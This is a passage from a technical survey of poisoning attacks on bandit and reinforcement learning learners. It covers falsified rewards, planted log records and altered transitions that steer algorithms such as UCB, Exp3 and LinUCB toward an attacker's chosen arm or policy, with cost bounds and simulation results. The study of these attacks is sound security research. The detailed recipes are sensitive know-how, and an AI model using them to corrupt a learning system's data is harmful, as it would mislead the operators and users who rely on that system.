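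On the news site, where 4% of readers click article B, even that condition cannot be met in practice. At 95% confidence, 2β does not drop below 0.04 until the site has shown B more than 32,000 times. UCB chooses B over A only when B's bonus is at least 0.06, so it shows B at most about 625·log t times by round t and would take more than 10²² rounds to reach 32,000.

A sudden run of bad reviews might trigger a filter, so a second version of the attack adds at most f fake records per arm at a time and pauses between batches. If a batch leaves the rival's average a distance g below μ̂_target − 2β(N_target), the rival's bonus stays smaller than g until about round exp(N_i·(g/3σ)²), and the attacker schedules the next batch before then. The bound on the total number of records is the same as without the batch limit. The attacker computes the longest pause that keeps the attack working, and the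 theorem does not cover a site that enforces a longer one. The guarantee also requires a first batch large enough to put the rival below the target, since otherwise the formula gives a negative pause.

The method extends to any learner that pulls an arm only a limited number of times while that arm's average reward is below the highest average, such as Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. Against ε-greedy, the attacker must add enough records to outweigh the genuine rewards from later exploration. The attacker must also outweigh any feedback that the learner did not request, such as from readers who find article A through a search engine. If such feedback arrives at a steady rate, the attack cost grows linearly in T.

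Zeng and colleagues tested both versions on film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset. Each of ten films was an arm that gave a reward of 0 or 1 with a probability taken from its ratings, and the target was the least popular film. With c = 0.2, σ = 0.5 and batches of ten, UCB chose the target in 99.68% of a million rounds under either version. Most of the remaining rounds were the 346 pulls that each of the other nine films received before the attacker acted. When the researchers added the same fake records at random times, UCB chose the target in 0.02% of rounds. An attacker therefore has to follow the learner's counts and averages closely, which is easier on a site that publishes ratings than on one that logs clicks.

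In a simulation with ten arms and little noise, the attack on Thompson sampling needed an average of 17.65 fake records to reach 99.99%. An attack allowed to use rewards outside the valid range needed nine.

### Records planted before deployment

Zeng and colleagues (October 2026) analysed an attacker that loses access when the system goes live. Before launch, the attacker reads the genuine log and adds fake records to it, knowing the learning algorithm, the horizon and the valid range of rewards. It aims to make UCB choose the target arm in every round after launch, with probability at least 1 − δ.

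The hardest target is one whose true mean is at or near the lowest possible reward. Take that lowest reward as 0 and the highest as R. The attacker can plant records that give the target a reward of R, so its average is high at launch, but from then on nearly every round adds a genuine reward of about 0. If the attacker has planted n_target such records, the average has sunk to about n_target·R/T by round T. To keep it at a height ρ until the end, the attacker needs

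n_target ≈ Tρ / R.

The target's own bonus is close to zero by then, so every rival's total must fit under ρ. However many zeros the attacker plants, a rival's average cannot go below 0, and its bonus must therefore be at most ρ:

3σ√(log T / N_i) ≤ ρ, which means N_i ≥ 9σ² log T / ρ².

The genuine log is short and UCB does not pull the rival after launch, so nearly all of these N_i records have to be fake. With K − 1 rivals the whole cost is about

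Tρ/R + 9σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ².

Raising ρ costs more target records and saves rival records. The sum is smallest at ρ = (18Rσ²(K − 1) log T / T)^(1/3), where it equals

3 · ( 9σ²(K − 1) T² log T / 4R² )^(1/3).

This is of order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3), far more than the logarithmic cost of an attacker who can return during learning.

For a million rounds, two arms, rewards between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.5, the best height is about 0.04. The attacker plants about 39,600 records that favor the target arm and 19,800 that assign the other arm a reward of 0. The total is about 59,000, or nearly 6% of the horizon. The formula is asymptotic, so it omits terms that become negligible only as T grows. With the same numbers, the paper's exact procedure uses about 56,500 records, 73% of them for the target.

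The split between promotion and suppression comes from the two exponents. Raising ρ by 1% increases the target records by 1% and reduces the rival records by about 2%. These changes cancel when the total number of records is at its minimum, so the target must receive twice as many records as all the rivals together. Any attack that achieves this minimum must split its records in this way. To see why, let M be the total number of rival records. The two requirements above imply that n_target²·M is at least 9σ²(K − 1)T² log T / R², whatever ρ is. For a fixed total n_target + M, that product is largest when n_target = 2M, and at the minimum total this largest value only just meets the requirement. Any other split therefore needs more records. Both this result and the optimality of the total hold to leading order in T.

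A target whose mean is well above the lowest reward takes far fewer fake records to promote, because genuine rewards then hold its average up. The attacker needs only to shrink the rivals' bonuses. If the target's mean is at least ε above the minimum, this takes about 9σ² log T / ε² fake records per rival, or order K log T in total. In the two-arm example with ε = 0.5, some 120 fake zeros and a single fake 1 are enough. The attacker must establish ε before launch from the genuine log alone. If the target averages 0.9 there, the attacker needs about 190 genuine records of it to show with 95% confidence that its mean is at least 0.5 above the minimum. With only a handful, an attacker following the recipe must assume the worst case and plant tens of thousands of records, which may be unnecessary.

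Zeng and colleagues also give constructions for two other learners. Thompson sampling leads to the same two-thirds share but with a larger constant, which means about 76,000 records in the two-arm example. Against ε-greedy, the target's share is one half. ε-greedy has no bonus to shrink, and the attacker only has to outweigh the few rewards that random exploration will collect from each rival. The required number of rival records then grows as 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ², and the total is of order √(TK log T) when the exploration rate falls as 1/t. With two arms, a million rounds and an exploration rate of 2/t, that is about 10,000 records. The attack therefore needs fewer records against ε-greedy than against UCB, whereas an attacker who can change rewards during learning needs less corruption against UCB. The construction assumes that the attacker wrote the entire log.

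The 2026 experiments use a larger MovieLens release with 25 million ratings, counting ratings of at least four as 1 and lower ratings as 0. The target was *Glitter*, the film with the lowest nonzero share of good ratings (11 out of 669), and the rivals were the films with the most ratings. Each film started with five genuine records. UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after launch, in every repetition and at every horizon and number of films tested. For ten films and a million rounds, the leading-order formula gives about 124,000 fake records. As T grew, the ratio of the observed number of fake records to the formula's value approached 1, and the target's share of the records approached two thirds.

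For comparison, the researchers ran an online attack that sets every rival's reward to 0. After a million rounds, UCB was still choosing other films nearly half the time. *Glitter*'s mean of 0.016 is so close to zero that UCB needs about 115,000 pulls of each rival to tell them apart, and nine rivals would take up all million rounds.

These results assume that the site trusts its whole log and that the genuine part is short. A longer genuine part makes the averages harder to shift, but it also shrinks the bonuses that the attacker would otherwise have to shrink. The paper leaves open which effect is larger.

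### An attacker who cannot see the learner's choice

Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, return to the attacker who must commit to false rewards before the learner picks an arm. All rewards, genuine or false, lie between 0 and 1. They measure the attack by the number of rounds in which the attacker changes any reward, even if the learner picks an arm whose reward is unchanged.

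To copy the earlier attacks, this attacker would have to lower the rival arms' rewards in every round. The paper instead concentrates the attack at the start.

1. For the first C₁ rounds, every arm pays 0. All arms look equally bad, so the learner keeps trying them in turn and collects many zeros from each.
2. For the next C₂ rounds, the target pays 1 and the others still pay 0. The learner moves to the target, whose average climbs.
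3. After that, the attacker does nothing.

The first phase achieves what a more powerful attacker achieves by observing the learner. If only the target had looked good from the start, the learner would have pulled the rival arms only a few times, and a few genuine rewards could have restored their averages.

In the third phase the target's average falls towards its true mean μ, and the rivals must stay below it. The version of UCB in this study uses a bonus of √(log T / N), so a rival with N zeros stays below μ once N exceeds log T / μ². The attacker therefore needs about that many rounds per arm. Xu and colleagues prove that a total of order K log T / μ² makes UCB pull the target in all but O(K log T / μ²) rounds, with probability at least 1 − 1/T. Thompson sampling has a bound of the same order. For ε-greedy with a constant exploration rate ε, the total is of order Tε/μ + K, up to logarithmic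 factors. An attacker who does not know μ can estimate it from genuine rewards during the first phase.

The simulation has two arms with means 0.9 and 0.8 and runs for 50,000 rounds, with the arm at 0.8 as the target. Since log T / μ² is 16.9, 17 zero rewards per arm are enough, and the first phase against UCB lasted 34 rounds. The second phase lasted 66 rounds, about as many as the target arm needs to bring its average from 0 back up to 0.8. After these 100 rounds, the learner almost never pulled the better arm again. Attacking Thompson sampling also took 100 rounds, and attacking ε-greedy took 300.

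The bound weakens quickly as μ falls. With ten films and a million rounds, K log T / μ² for *Glitter* is about 511,000, over half the horizon, and at μ = 0 it is undefined. The planted records discussed above still work at μ = 0, because the attacker plants enough praise before launch to hold up the target's average until the last round.

Random choice does not protect a learner from this type of attacker if the learner uses only each arm's average reward and number of pulls. Xu and colleagues prove that every such learner with o(T) regret in the absence of an attack suffers linear regret on some task when the attacker changes o(T) rounds. The learner treats its averages as unbiased and has no other statistic that could reveal a bias. The theorem does not cover the robust algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, which keeps separate averages for several copies of a learner. It also does not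 cover Exp3, which does not assume that rewards come from a fixed distribution and guarantees low regret against any sequence of rewards fixed in advance.

Ma and Zhou (2023) prove in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* that Exp3 is no safer than the other algorithms once the attacker sees the chosen arm. The learner tries to minimise losses between 0 and 1. The attacker raises the loss of every non-target arm to 1 and leaves the target's loss alone. The learner's regret guarantee then applies to the false losses, under which the target is best. If the target's loss stays at least ρ below 1 and the learner's regret is of order T^α, the attack cost is at most of order T^α/ρ, or √T for Exp3. If the target's loss can reach 1, the attacker must also lower it slightly, by an amount that shrinks over time, and the cost rises to order T^((1+α)/2), or T^(3/4) for Exp3. In general, no attack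 that works against every such learner can have a cost below order T^α.

In a test with a target loss of 0.5 and a rival loss of 0, Exp3 chose the target in 98.5% of a million rounds, and the attacker changed the losses by a total of about 14,500. When the target's loss was 1 throughout, Exp3 chose it in 92.4% of rounds, and the total change was about 114,000. A robust variant of Exp3 that allowed for a total change of T^0.9 still chose the target in 50.7% of rounds.

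### Arms that share features

A site with thousands of articles would learn too slowly if it treated each one separately. A linear bandit gives each arm a feature vector x_a and assumes that the arm's mean reward is x_a·θ, where all arms share the unknown vector θ. A click on one article then changes the estimates for every article with similar features. LinUCB, the standard learner for this setting, estimates θ by regression and adds a bonus to the estimated rewards of arms whose features are rare in its data.

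An attacker who lowers the rewards of a rival therefore risks lowering the target too. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, found that for some targets this makes the attack impossible at a cost of o(T). If the learner pulls the target nearly all the time, it receives a number of genuine target rewards proportional to T, and alterations totalling o(T) cannot hide the target's true mean. The attacker must then find a false vector θ̃ with three properties:

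- x_target·θ̃ = x_target·θ, so that the target's reward is unchanged;
- x_a·θ̃ < x_target·θ̃ for every other arm a;
- θ̃ has length at most 1, so that the false rewards are on the same scale as genuine ones.

If such a vector θ̃ exists, the attacker replaces each rival arm's reward with x_a·θ̃ plus noise. Any no-regret learner then pulls the target arm in all but a few rounds, and the attacker changes rewards only in those rounds. If no such vector exists, no attack whose total change to the rewards is o(T) succeeds against LinUCB. A quadratic program gives the largest margin by which the target can beat the other arms, and the task is attackable exactly when that margin is positive.

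Suppose the target is an article that is half politics and half sport, and the site also has an all-politics article and an all-sport article. The target's features are the average of the other two articles' features, so under any θ̃ its reward is the average of their rewards, and it can at best tie with them. Even altering the target's own rewards does not help, because no linear model gives it a strictly higher reward than both of the others.

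In a second case, the site's only feature is the size of a headline, and the target is half the size of a better one. If the target's reward is a positive number v, the model predicts a reward of 2v for the larger headline. The attacker can put the target ahead only by making its apparent reward negative, so that doubling the size doubles the loss. This requires taking more than v from nearly every target reward. With v = 0.04, the total change over a million rounds is at least about 40,000, and it grows in proportion to T. The attack is impossible on a site where every reward must be 0 or 1.

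The second case depends on whether the site's model includes a constant feature, equal to 1 for every headline. If it does, the model can represent larger headlines doing worse, so the attacker can keep the target at v and place the larger headline below it. The constant feature makes no difference for the mixed article, since the average of 1 and 1 is still 1.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three arms whose features are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and θ = (1, 1). The rewards are 1, 3 and 1, and the first arm is the target. The features of the other two arms add up to four times the target's, so their rewards must add up to 4 whenever the target's reward is 1. At least one of them must then be 2 or more, so the target cannot have the highest reward. Without the third arm, the attacker can use θ̃ = (−2, 1), which keeps the target's reward at 1 and lowers the second arm's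 from 3 to 0.

The theorem shows that LinUCB resists attack on such tasks, but other no-regret learners may not, because a learner has to use the relation between the arms to benefit from it. A plain UCB learner that ignored the features and kept a separate average for each of the three arms would have o(T) regret, yet the attack of Jun and colleagues would steer it with a total change to the rewards that grows only logarithmically in T. An ordinary bandit is the special case of the theorem in which every arm has its own feature, so some θ̃ always exists.

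The attack above requires knowing θ. An attacker who doesn't know θ starts with a stage that imitates a task in which the target is best, so that the learner pulls the target often and the attacker can measure its genuine reward. The attacker then checks whether a suitable θ̃ exists and, if so, attacks with it. Against LinUCB, a first stage of √T rounds is best, and the attacker changes the rewards by a total of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Against Robust Phase Elimination, a linear learner designed to withstand altered rewards, the total is of order T^(4/5).

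This attack has a conspicuous step when the learner first pulls the target in the second stage. The attacker must then correct all the earlier false target rewards with a single change, which can be up to √T times the size of the original error, or 1,000 times over a million rounds. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a learner could notice the change in rewards between the stages.

In simulations with 30 arms, ten features and 10,000 rounds, both attacks made LinUCB and Robust Phase Elimination pull the target arm in most rounds, and the attacker who had to estimate θ changed the rewards by a larger total amount. The researchers redrew each random task until it was attackable, so the simulations don't show how common attackable tasks are. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues have since extended the condition to tasks with many steps.

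### Choosing several arms at once

In a combinatorial bandit, the learner chooses a set of basic arms in each round, such as the articles to list on a site. It observes a separate outcome for each arm, such as whether a reader clicks the article, and receives a reward that depends on all the outcomes. Treating every possible set as a single arm would make the logarithmic guarantee useless, because the attacker would have to corrupt rewards for each one, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten articles from a thousand. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls a task attackable only if the attack works at horizons that grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of basic arms. The paper measures an attack by the number of outcomes the attacker changes.

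Their attack sets the outcome of every basic arm outside the target set to 0 and leaves the other outcomes unchanged. Its success depends on a gap, which is the target set's true reward minus the most that any other set could earn if only the target's basic arms gave any reward. If the gap is positive, the task is attackable, and if it is negative, some good learner resists every attack of the permitted cost. Suppose the site shows two articles at a time and the target list contains articles with click rates of 0.02 and 0.03. Any other list includes at most one of them, so it earns at most 0.03 after the attack, while the target earns 0.05. The gap is therefore 0.02, and the attack works whatever the click rates of the other articles.

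Routing gives an example of the opposite kind. A learner looks for the quickest route, and each stretch of road takes between 0 and 1 minutes. The target route has five stretches of 0.9 minutes each, 4.5 in all, while another route has a single stretch. The attacker can make that single stretch appear to take at most 1 minute, so it still looks faster than the target route. To make the learner prefer the target route, the attacker would have to falsify the times on that route itself in nearly every round.

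When the gap is positive and the learner is CUCB, the usual extension of UCB to sets, the attack cost is log T times a polynomial in the number of basic arms, the size of the sets, 1/gap and 1/p. Here p is the smallest probability that choosing a set reveals the outcome of one of its members. For ranked lists, p can be very small because a reader who clicks on the first article may never look at the last.

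The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the average outcomes. In an ordinary bandit, an attacker without this knowledge needs little extra poisoning, because it can estimate the averages during the attack. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a combinatorial task that an attacker can exploit only if it knows the averages in advance. So no single strategy that lacks this knowledge can work on every combinatorial task that an informed attacker could exploit.

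## Computing a poisoned environment that teaches a chosen policy

An attacker steering a bandit only has to make every other arm look worse than the target arm. In a Markov decision process, a false reward in one state also changes how good actions look in the states that lead there, so the attacker has to account for the combined effect of all its changes. Researchers treat this as the optimisation problem of finding the smallest change to the environment that makes the target policy best by a margin m. The studies below assume that the attacker knows the environment, or at least has the data from which the learner will estimate it.

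### Changing the rewards in a stored log

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, attack a learner that works from a log of past experience. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learner estimates transition probabilities from how often each action led to each next state, and each action's reward by averaging. It then computes the best policy for the estimated environment as if the estimates were exact. The attacker can read the log and knows how the learner makes its estimates, but changes only the rewards.

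The attacker looks for the rewards closest to the original ones that satisfy three conditions:

1. R̂(s, a) is the average of the altered rewards for action a in state s.
2. Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, target(s′)), where P̂ is the learner's estimate of the transitions.
3. Q(s, target(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + m for every state s and every action a other than the target's.

The second condition is the Bellman equation, with the maximum of Q over the next state's actions replaced by the Q-value of the target's action. The maximum would make the condition non-linear, and the third condition guarantees that the target's action attains it. Since the attacker leaves the recorded states alone, P̂ is fixed, and all three conditions are linear in the unknowns. The problem is therefore convex, whether the attacker minimises the total change or the square root of the sum of squared changes.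 Any solution that small adjustments cannot improve is then the best one overall, and standard software finds it.

A solution always exists if the attacker can write any reward into the log. If every target action has a reward of (1 − γ)m and every other action has a reward of −γm, then in every state the target action has a Q-value of m and the others have 0, regardless of the state transitions. If rewards must stay within a fixed range, some target policies may be impossible to teach.

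Ma and colleagues also bound the cost in advance. Let d be the target's deficit, meaning the largest amount in any state by which the best other action's Q-value exceeds the target action's, plus m. If the log has n records and at least n_min for each action in each state, the smallest total change lies between

½(1 − γ) · d · n_min and ½(1 + γ) · d · n.

For the upper bound, the attacker raises the Q-values of all target actions by d/2 and lowers all others by d/2, which closes the deficit. By the Bellman equation, this changes no reward by more than ½(1 + γ)d. For the lower bound, some Q-value must change by at least d/2. Changing rewards by at most x can change a Q-value by at most x/(1 − γ), because the change can recur at every later step. The attacker must therefore change at least one average reward by at least ½(1 − γ)d, in a log whose number of records is already fixed.

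Both bounds grow linearly with the size of the logged dataset if its mix of actions stays the same, whereas the total change to rewards in the online attacks on bandits grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

### A two-state example

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and in each the learner can stay or move to the other. Staying in B gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to go to B and stay there, for a discounted return of 10 starting from B and 9 starting from A. The attacker wants the learner to stay in A and leave B instead.

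The target policy earns no reward, so both states have value 0 under it. If the learner follows the target policy afterwards, staying in B is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and leaving A is worth 0. For the target actions to be better by a margin of 0.1, the values of these two actions must fall to −0.1. The attacker therefore lowers the reward for staying in B by 1.1 and the reward for leaving A by 0.1, and does not change the rewards for the target actions.

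In the genuine environment, staying in B is worth 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 more than leaving. A cut of 1.1 to the reward for staying is still enough because it applies every time the agent stays, and most of the value of staying comes from staying again at the next step.

With one record of each action in each state, the total change is 1.2. If the attacker may also change the target's rewards, it can reduce the total to about 1.105 by raising "stay in A" by 0.053 and lowering "stay in B" by 1.053. The higher reward for staying in A makes leaving unattractive, so the attacker no longer has to change the reward for "leave A". The deficit is 1.9 + 0.1 = 2, and the two bounds are 0.1 and 7.6. The total lies between them, but they are too far apart to give an attacker a good estimate of it.

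### The maze and vehicle experiments

Ma and colleagues use a similar pair of states, in which staying gives a reward of 1 in both and moving gives 0. The attacker wants the learner to move every time, with a margin of 1. The smallest attack that achieves this, measured by the square root of the sum of squared reward changes, swaps the two rewards. They contrast this with reward shaping, which adds rewards to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Shaping the same log lowers every reward by 1, and the learner still stays.

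In one of the larger mazes, each ordinary cell gives the learner a reward of −1 and each grey cell gives −10. The best policy under the original rewards takes a detour around the grey cells, while the target policy goes straight through two of them. The attack succeeds by changing the rewards by 2.64 in Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares), compared with a norm of 21.61 for the original rewards. In another maze, the learner can end at a near exit with a reward of 1 or a far exit with a reward of 2, and each step on the way gives −1. A change of 0.38 is enough to send the learner to the far exit, compared with a norm of 11.09 for the original rewards.

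An attacker who instead minimises the total change alters few records. In the first maze, the attack raises only the reward for the action "go up" in the final cell, by 3.27. The learner stays in that cell once it arrives, so it can collect the false reward indefinitely. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more, so the learner takes two penalties of 10 to get there sooner. This attack is easy to miss in a search for suspicious patterns, but a simple range check would catch it because no genuine reward in that maze exceeds 2. In the second maze, the attacker alters 12 of the 124 rewards, by 1.05 in total.

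The other learner is a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems whose next state depends linearly on the current state and the control applied. It fits a quadratic loss to the log and then acts by the rule a = Ks + k, where s is the state, K is a matrix and k is a fixed vector. Only some choices of K and k are optimal for a quadratic loss, so the attacker chooses its own quadratic loss and targets the policy that is optimal for it. The attacker's exact problem is difficult because the learner's fit is itself a constrained optimisation. Ma and colleagues solve a stricter, convex version, which may change the rewards more than necessary.

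In the experiment, a simulated vehicle has learned from 400 steps of random driving to steer to (0, 0), and the attacker wants it to stop at (0, 1) instead. The attack barely changes the learner's feedback matrix K, and nearly all of the change in behaviour comes from the constant term k. The reward changes have a Euclidean norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. When the attacker minimises the sum of the absolute changes, it alters only 10 of the 400 rewards, and that sum is 5.44, compared with 2,088.57 for the original rewards.

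These attacks only had to move the vehicle's destination by one unit and switch the maze learner to another short route. The percentages would be higher for a target much worse than the true best policy, because the cost bounds grow in proportion to that gap.

### Changing rewards and transitions together

In some applications, an attacker may find it easier to change which state an action leads to than to change its reward. For example, customers' orders determine how much stock a warehouse has the next day, so an attacker can alter the transitions by placing orders. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) lists other methods, such as changing a setting of the training simulator or the states the learner observes. Small changes can matter because, as *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) points out, errors in a learned transition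 model accumulate over a long plan.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, studied changes to rewards and changes to transitions separately. In their extended paper, Rakhsha and colleagues combine them and put a single price on the result:

cost = ( Σ_{s,a} [ C_r · |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| + C_p · Σ_s′ |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ]^p )^(1/p).

Here R and P are the genuine rewards and transitions, and R̂ and P̂ are the poisoned ones. With p = 1, the formula adds up the changes over all state-action pairs, and as p goes to infinity, it gives the largest change to any one pair. The weights C_r and C_p set how much changes to rewards count relative to changes to transitions. Moving 10% of the probability from one next state to another is a change of 0.2, since one probability falls by 0.1 and the other rises by 0.1. At the weights used in the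 simulations, C_r = 3 and C_p = 1, changing a reward by 0.1 counts as much as moving 15% of the probability. The attacker must choose the weights, and the mix of changes that minimizes the total depends on them.

The margin is also different. Each policy has a score, which is its average reward per step or, for learners that discount future rewards, its discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ. The target policy's score must exceed every other policy's by at least m.

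### Why it is enough to beat the neighbours

An environment with S states and K actions has K^S policies, or about 10³⁰ for 100 states and two actions, which is too many to check the target policy against each one. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only needs to make the target outperform its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. There are S(K − 1) neighbours, or 100 in this example.

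The proof uses an identity. If a neighbour takes action a in state s and otherwise follows the target, then

score(target) − score(neighbour) = μ(s) · [ Q(s, target(s)) − Q(s, a) ],

where μ(s) is the share of time that the neighbour spends in s, and Q is the value of each action to a learner that follows the target afterwards. The rest goes as follows.

1. If the target beats all its neighbours, the identity shows that its action has the highest Q-value in every state, so the target is the only best policy.
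2. Take any policy that differs from the target in several states. Since it is worse than the target, there is at least one state where switching to the target's action improves it.
3. Make that switch, and repeat until only one difference is left. The score has not fallen along the way, and the last policy is a neighbour.
4. The neighbour trails the target by at least m, so the original policy does too.

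The proof assumes that the learner keeps visiting every state, whatever policy it follows. The two-state example does not satisfy this assumption, because a learner that follows the target policy settles in A and never returns to B. Its action in B then has no effect on its long-run average reward, so a margin in Q-values is the sensible choice for this example.

The assumption holds if each action goes wrong one time in ten, so that a learner trying to stay leaves and one trying to leave stays. Suppose this learner maximises its average reward. An attacker who leaves the target's rewards alone should lower the reward for each other action by

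[ score(neighbour) − score(target) + m ] / μ(s),

or by nothing if this is negative. The division is there because a cut in state s affects the neighbour's score only when it is in s. The neighbour that stays in B spends half its time there and scores 0.5, while the target scores 0. With m = 0.1 the cut is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The neighbour that leaves A scores 0 and spends half its time in A, so the cut is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After these cuts, both neighbours score −0.1. The remaining policy, which leaves A and stays in B, scores −0.2, in line with the theorem.

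### How much the attack must cost

An attacker who changes only rewards never needs to change any reward by more than the largest of these cuts, which is the largest change in the attack above. At least one reward must change by at least that cut multiplied by half the overlap. The overlap measures how similar the destinations of the two least similar actions are, from 0 (never the same state) to 1 (identical). In the example with errors, the overlap is 0.2, so the bounds on the largest change are 0.12 and 1.2. The true minimum is 0.6, reached when the attacker raises both target rewards by 0.6 and lowers the reward for "stay in B" by 0.6.

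When the attacker can change transitions too, Rakhsha and colleagues prove an upper bound by constructing an attack. For every action outside the target policy, it takes probability away from the most valuable next states and gives it to the least valuable one. Moving a unit of probability from a state worth V to the worst state, worth V_min, lowers the action's Q-value by γ(V − V_min) at a cost of 2C_p. Getting the same reduction from the reward costs C_r for each unit. The attack therefore redirects transitions as long as

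γ · C_r · (V − V_min) > 2C_p,

and makes up the rest by cutting the reward, taking care not to lower the Q-value further than needed. With the weights 3 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, redirection is the better buy once the states differ in value by more than about 0.67. If they differ by 2, moving 10% of the probability lowers the Q-value by 0.198 and costs 0.2. A reward cut of 0.198 costs 0.594.

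The lower bound is

(1 − γ + γ·δ·overlap) / (2/C_r + γ·spread/C_p) · χ,

where χ is the largest cut required when m = 0, and the spread is the difference in value between the best and worst states for a learner following the target. The parameter δ keeps every state reachable by requiring each transition probability to stay at or above δ times its original value. A wide spread lowers the bound, since redirecting the learner then does more damage. At a discount of 0.99, with δ = 0.0001 and a spread of 2, the bound is less than half a percent of χ. It does establish that no successful attack is free when the target starts out worse than a neighbour, but it says little about the price.

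### When changing transitions alone fails

Changing transitions cannot teach every target policy. If all rewards are equal, every policy has the same score wherever its actions lead. The attack also fails if rewards differ by less than the margin.

The two-state example shows that the rewards need not be nearly equal. Every target action gives a reward of 0, so the target is worth 0 under any transitions. Staying in B gives an immediate reward of 1, and no later reward is negative, so it is worth at least 1. Even if the attacker sends a learner that stays in B to A forever afterwards, the learner still gains from staying once. Adding errors to the actions does not help the attacker, because the neighbour that stays in B still has a positive score.

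Rakhsha and colleagues give a condition that guarantees success. Suppose the attacker changes an action's transitions so that it almost always leads to the worst state. The target policy's future from the same state must then be worth enough more than the worst state to outweigh the action's immediate reward, with m(1 + D) to spare for the margin. Here D is the longest average time that a learner following the target takes to get from one state to another. The condition is not necessary, because an attacker may also improve the target by changing the transitions of the target's own actions.

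### Using the solution on a learner in action

To attack a learner that is still exploring, the attacker first computes the poisoned environment. Then, whenever the learner acts, the attacker draws the reward and next state from the poisoned environment instead of the real one. Unlike some other attacks, this one does not look at the learner's Q-values.

The offline solution with the smallest change is usually a poor choice online because it may raise the rewards of the target policy's own actions. As with a bandit, the attacker would then have to add the increase every time the learner takes those actions. In the two-state example, adding 0.053 to "stay in A" at each step would total about 53,000 over a million steps. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore require the online attacker to leave the rewards and transitions of the target's actions unchanged, so the attacker intervenes only when the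 learner deviates from the target.

This restriction also makes the problem easier. In general, finding the smallest joint attack is not a convex problem, because the share of time spent in each state depends on the transitions the attacker chooses. If the target policy's transitions are fixed, the attacker can compute the relevant quantities beforehand. The problem then becomes convex with linear constraints, and it splits into a separate small problem for each action outside the target policy.

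As in the oracle attack on bandits, the learner's regret limits how often it deviates. By the identity above, each deviation loses the learner at least m/μ_max in the poisoned environment, where μ_max is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target. The expected number of deviations over T steps is therefore at most

(μ_max / m) · ( regret + 2V_max ),

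where V_max is the largest value of any state, in absolute terms, and accounts for where the learner starts and finishes. The expected total cost is at most this number times the largest cost of any single change, when the attacker adds up its changes over time. Dividing both by T gives the average deviation and the average cost per step. Both fall to zero if the regret is o(T).

For learners that maximize discounted reward, Rakhsha and colleagues replace the regret with the number of steps on which the learner takes an action that no nearly optimal policy would take. In the poisoned environment, this equals the number of steps on which the learner deviates from the chosen policy. Q-learning with a constant exploration rate keeps deviating for as long as it runs, so the attacker's average cost levels off above zero.

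The guarantee can be weak over realistic horizons. Rakhsha and colleagues cite a regret bound of 34·D′·S·√(K·T·log(T/δ′)) for UCRL, a UCB-style algorithm for Markov decision processes. Here D′ is the diameter of the environment, which measures how long it takes to travel between states, and δ′ is the chance of error. For four states, two actions, a million steps and a 5% chance of error, the bound is at least 788,000, before the attacker divides by the margin. The diameter also depends on the attack. If the attacker makes good states very hard to reach, the learner may need longer to discover that the target is best. With a small δ, an attack that requires only small changes offline can therefore take effect slowly online.

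### What the simulations found

Rakhsha and colleagues simulated a chain of four states in which the learner moves left or right. Each action succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the learner to a random state. Two states give a reward of 0.5, one gives −0.5, and the researchers varied the fourth state's reward from −5 to 5. The target policy is to always move right. They also tested a navigation task with nine states and two actions. The offline experiments measured the size of an attack by its largest change to any state-action pair, weighting reward changes by 3 and transition changes by 1. They used a discount factor of 0.99.

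In both environments, changing rewards and transitions together could have a much lower cost than changing either alone. It also had a much lower cost than a joint attack that left the target's actions untouched. Attacks that changed rewards always had a solution, at a cost that rose with the margin. On the chain, attacks on transitions alone became impossible once the margin exceeded 0.75. In the conference paper's version of the chain, where the learner maximises its average reward, Rakhsha and colleagues found a limit of 0.85. Every action in a given state of the chain gives the same reward, so the learner never gains immediate reward by deviating, which helps an attacker who can only change transitions.

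The researchers lengthened the chain to see how computing time grows. The averages, in seconds, were as follows.

| Attack | 4 states | 20 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Rewards and transitions, target's actions untouched | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Transitions only | 3.09 | 14.98 | 126.97 |
| Rewards and transitions | 8.35 | 42.45 | 273.20 |

The two slower attacks solve the non-convex problem approximately by generating many altered versions of the environment, solving the easier problem from each, and keeping the result that requires the least poisoning. A better search might find attacks that require less poisoning, so the simulations, if anything, understate the advantage of joint poisoning.

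In the online experiments, Rakhsha and colleagues attacked UCRL and a Q-learning agent with an exploration parameter of 0.001. They used a margin of 0.1 and ran each experiment 20 times. When the attacker poisoned only actions outside the target policy, both learners adopted that policy at a low attack cost. The average deviation and average cost kept falling for UCRL but levelled off for Q-learning. The joint attack with the lowest offline cost had a total online cost that grew linearly with time. The test environments were small, and the attacker knew them completely. Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show which learning algorithms are most vulnerable.

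### Poisoning through a second agent

An attacker that cannot alter the learner's rewards or the rules of its environment may still be able to take part in that environment. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that shares its environment with another agent, whose actions affect the learner's rewards and transitions. The attacker controls this other agent during training. It tries to make the target policy the learner's best response while keeping the other agent's action probabilities as close as possible to their usual values.

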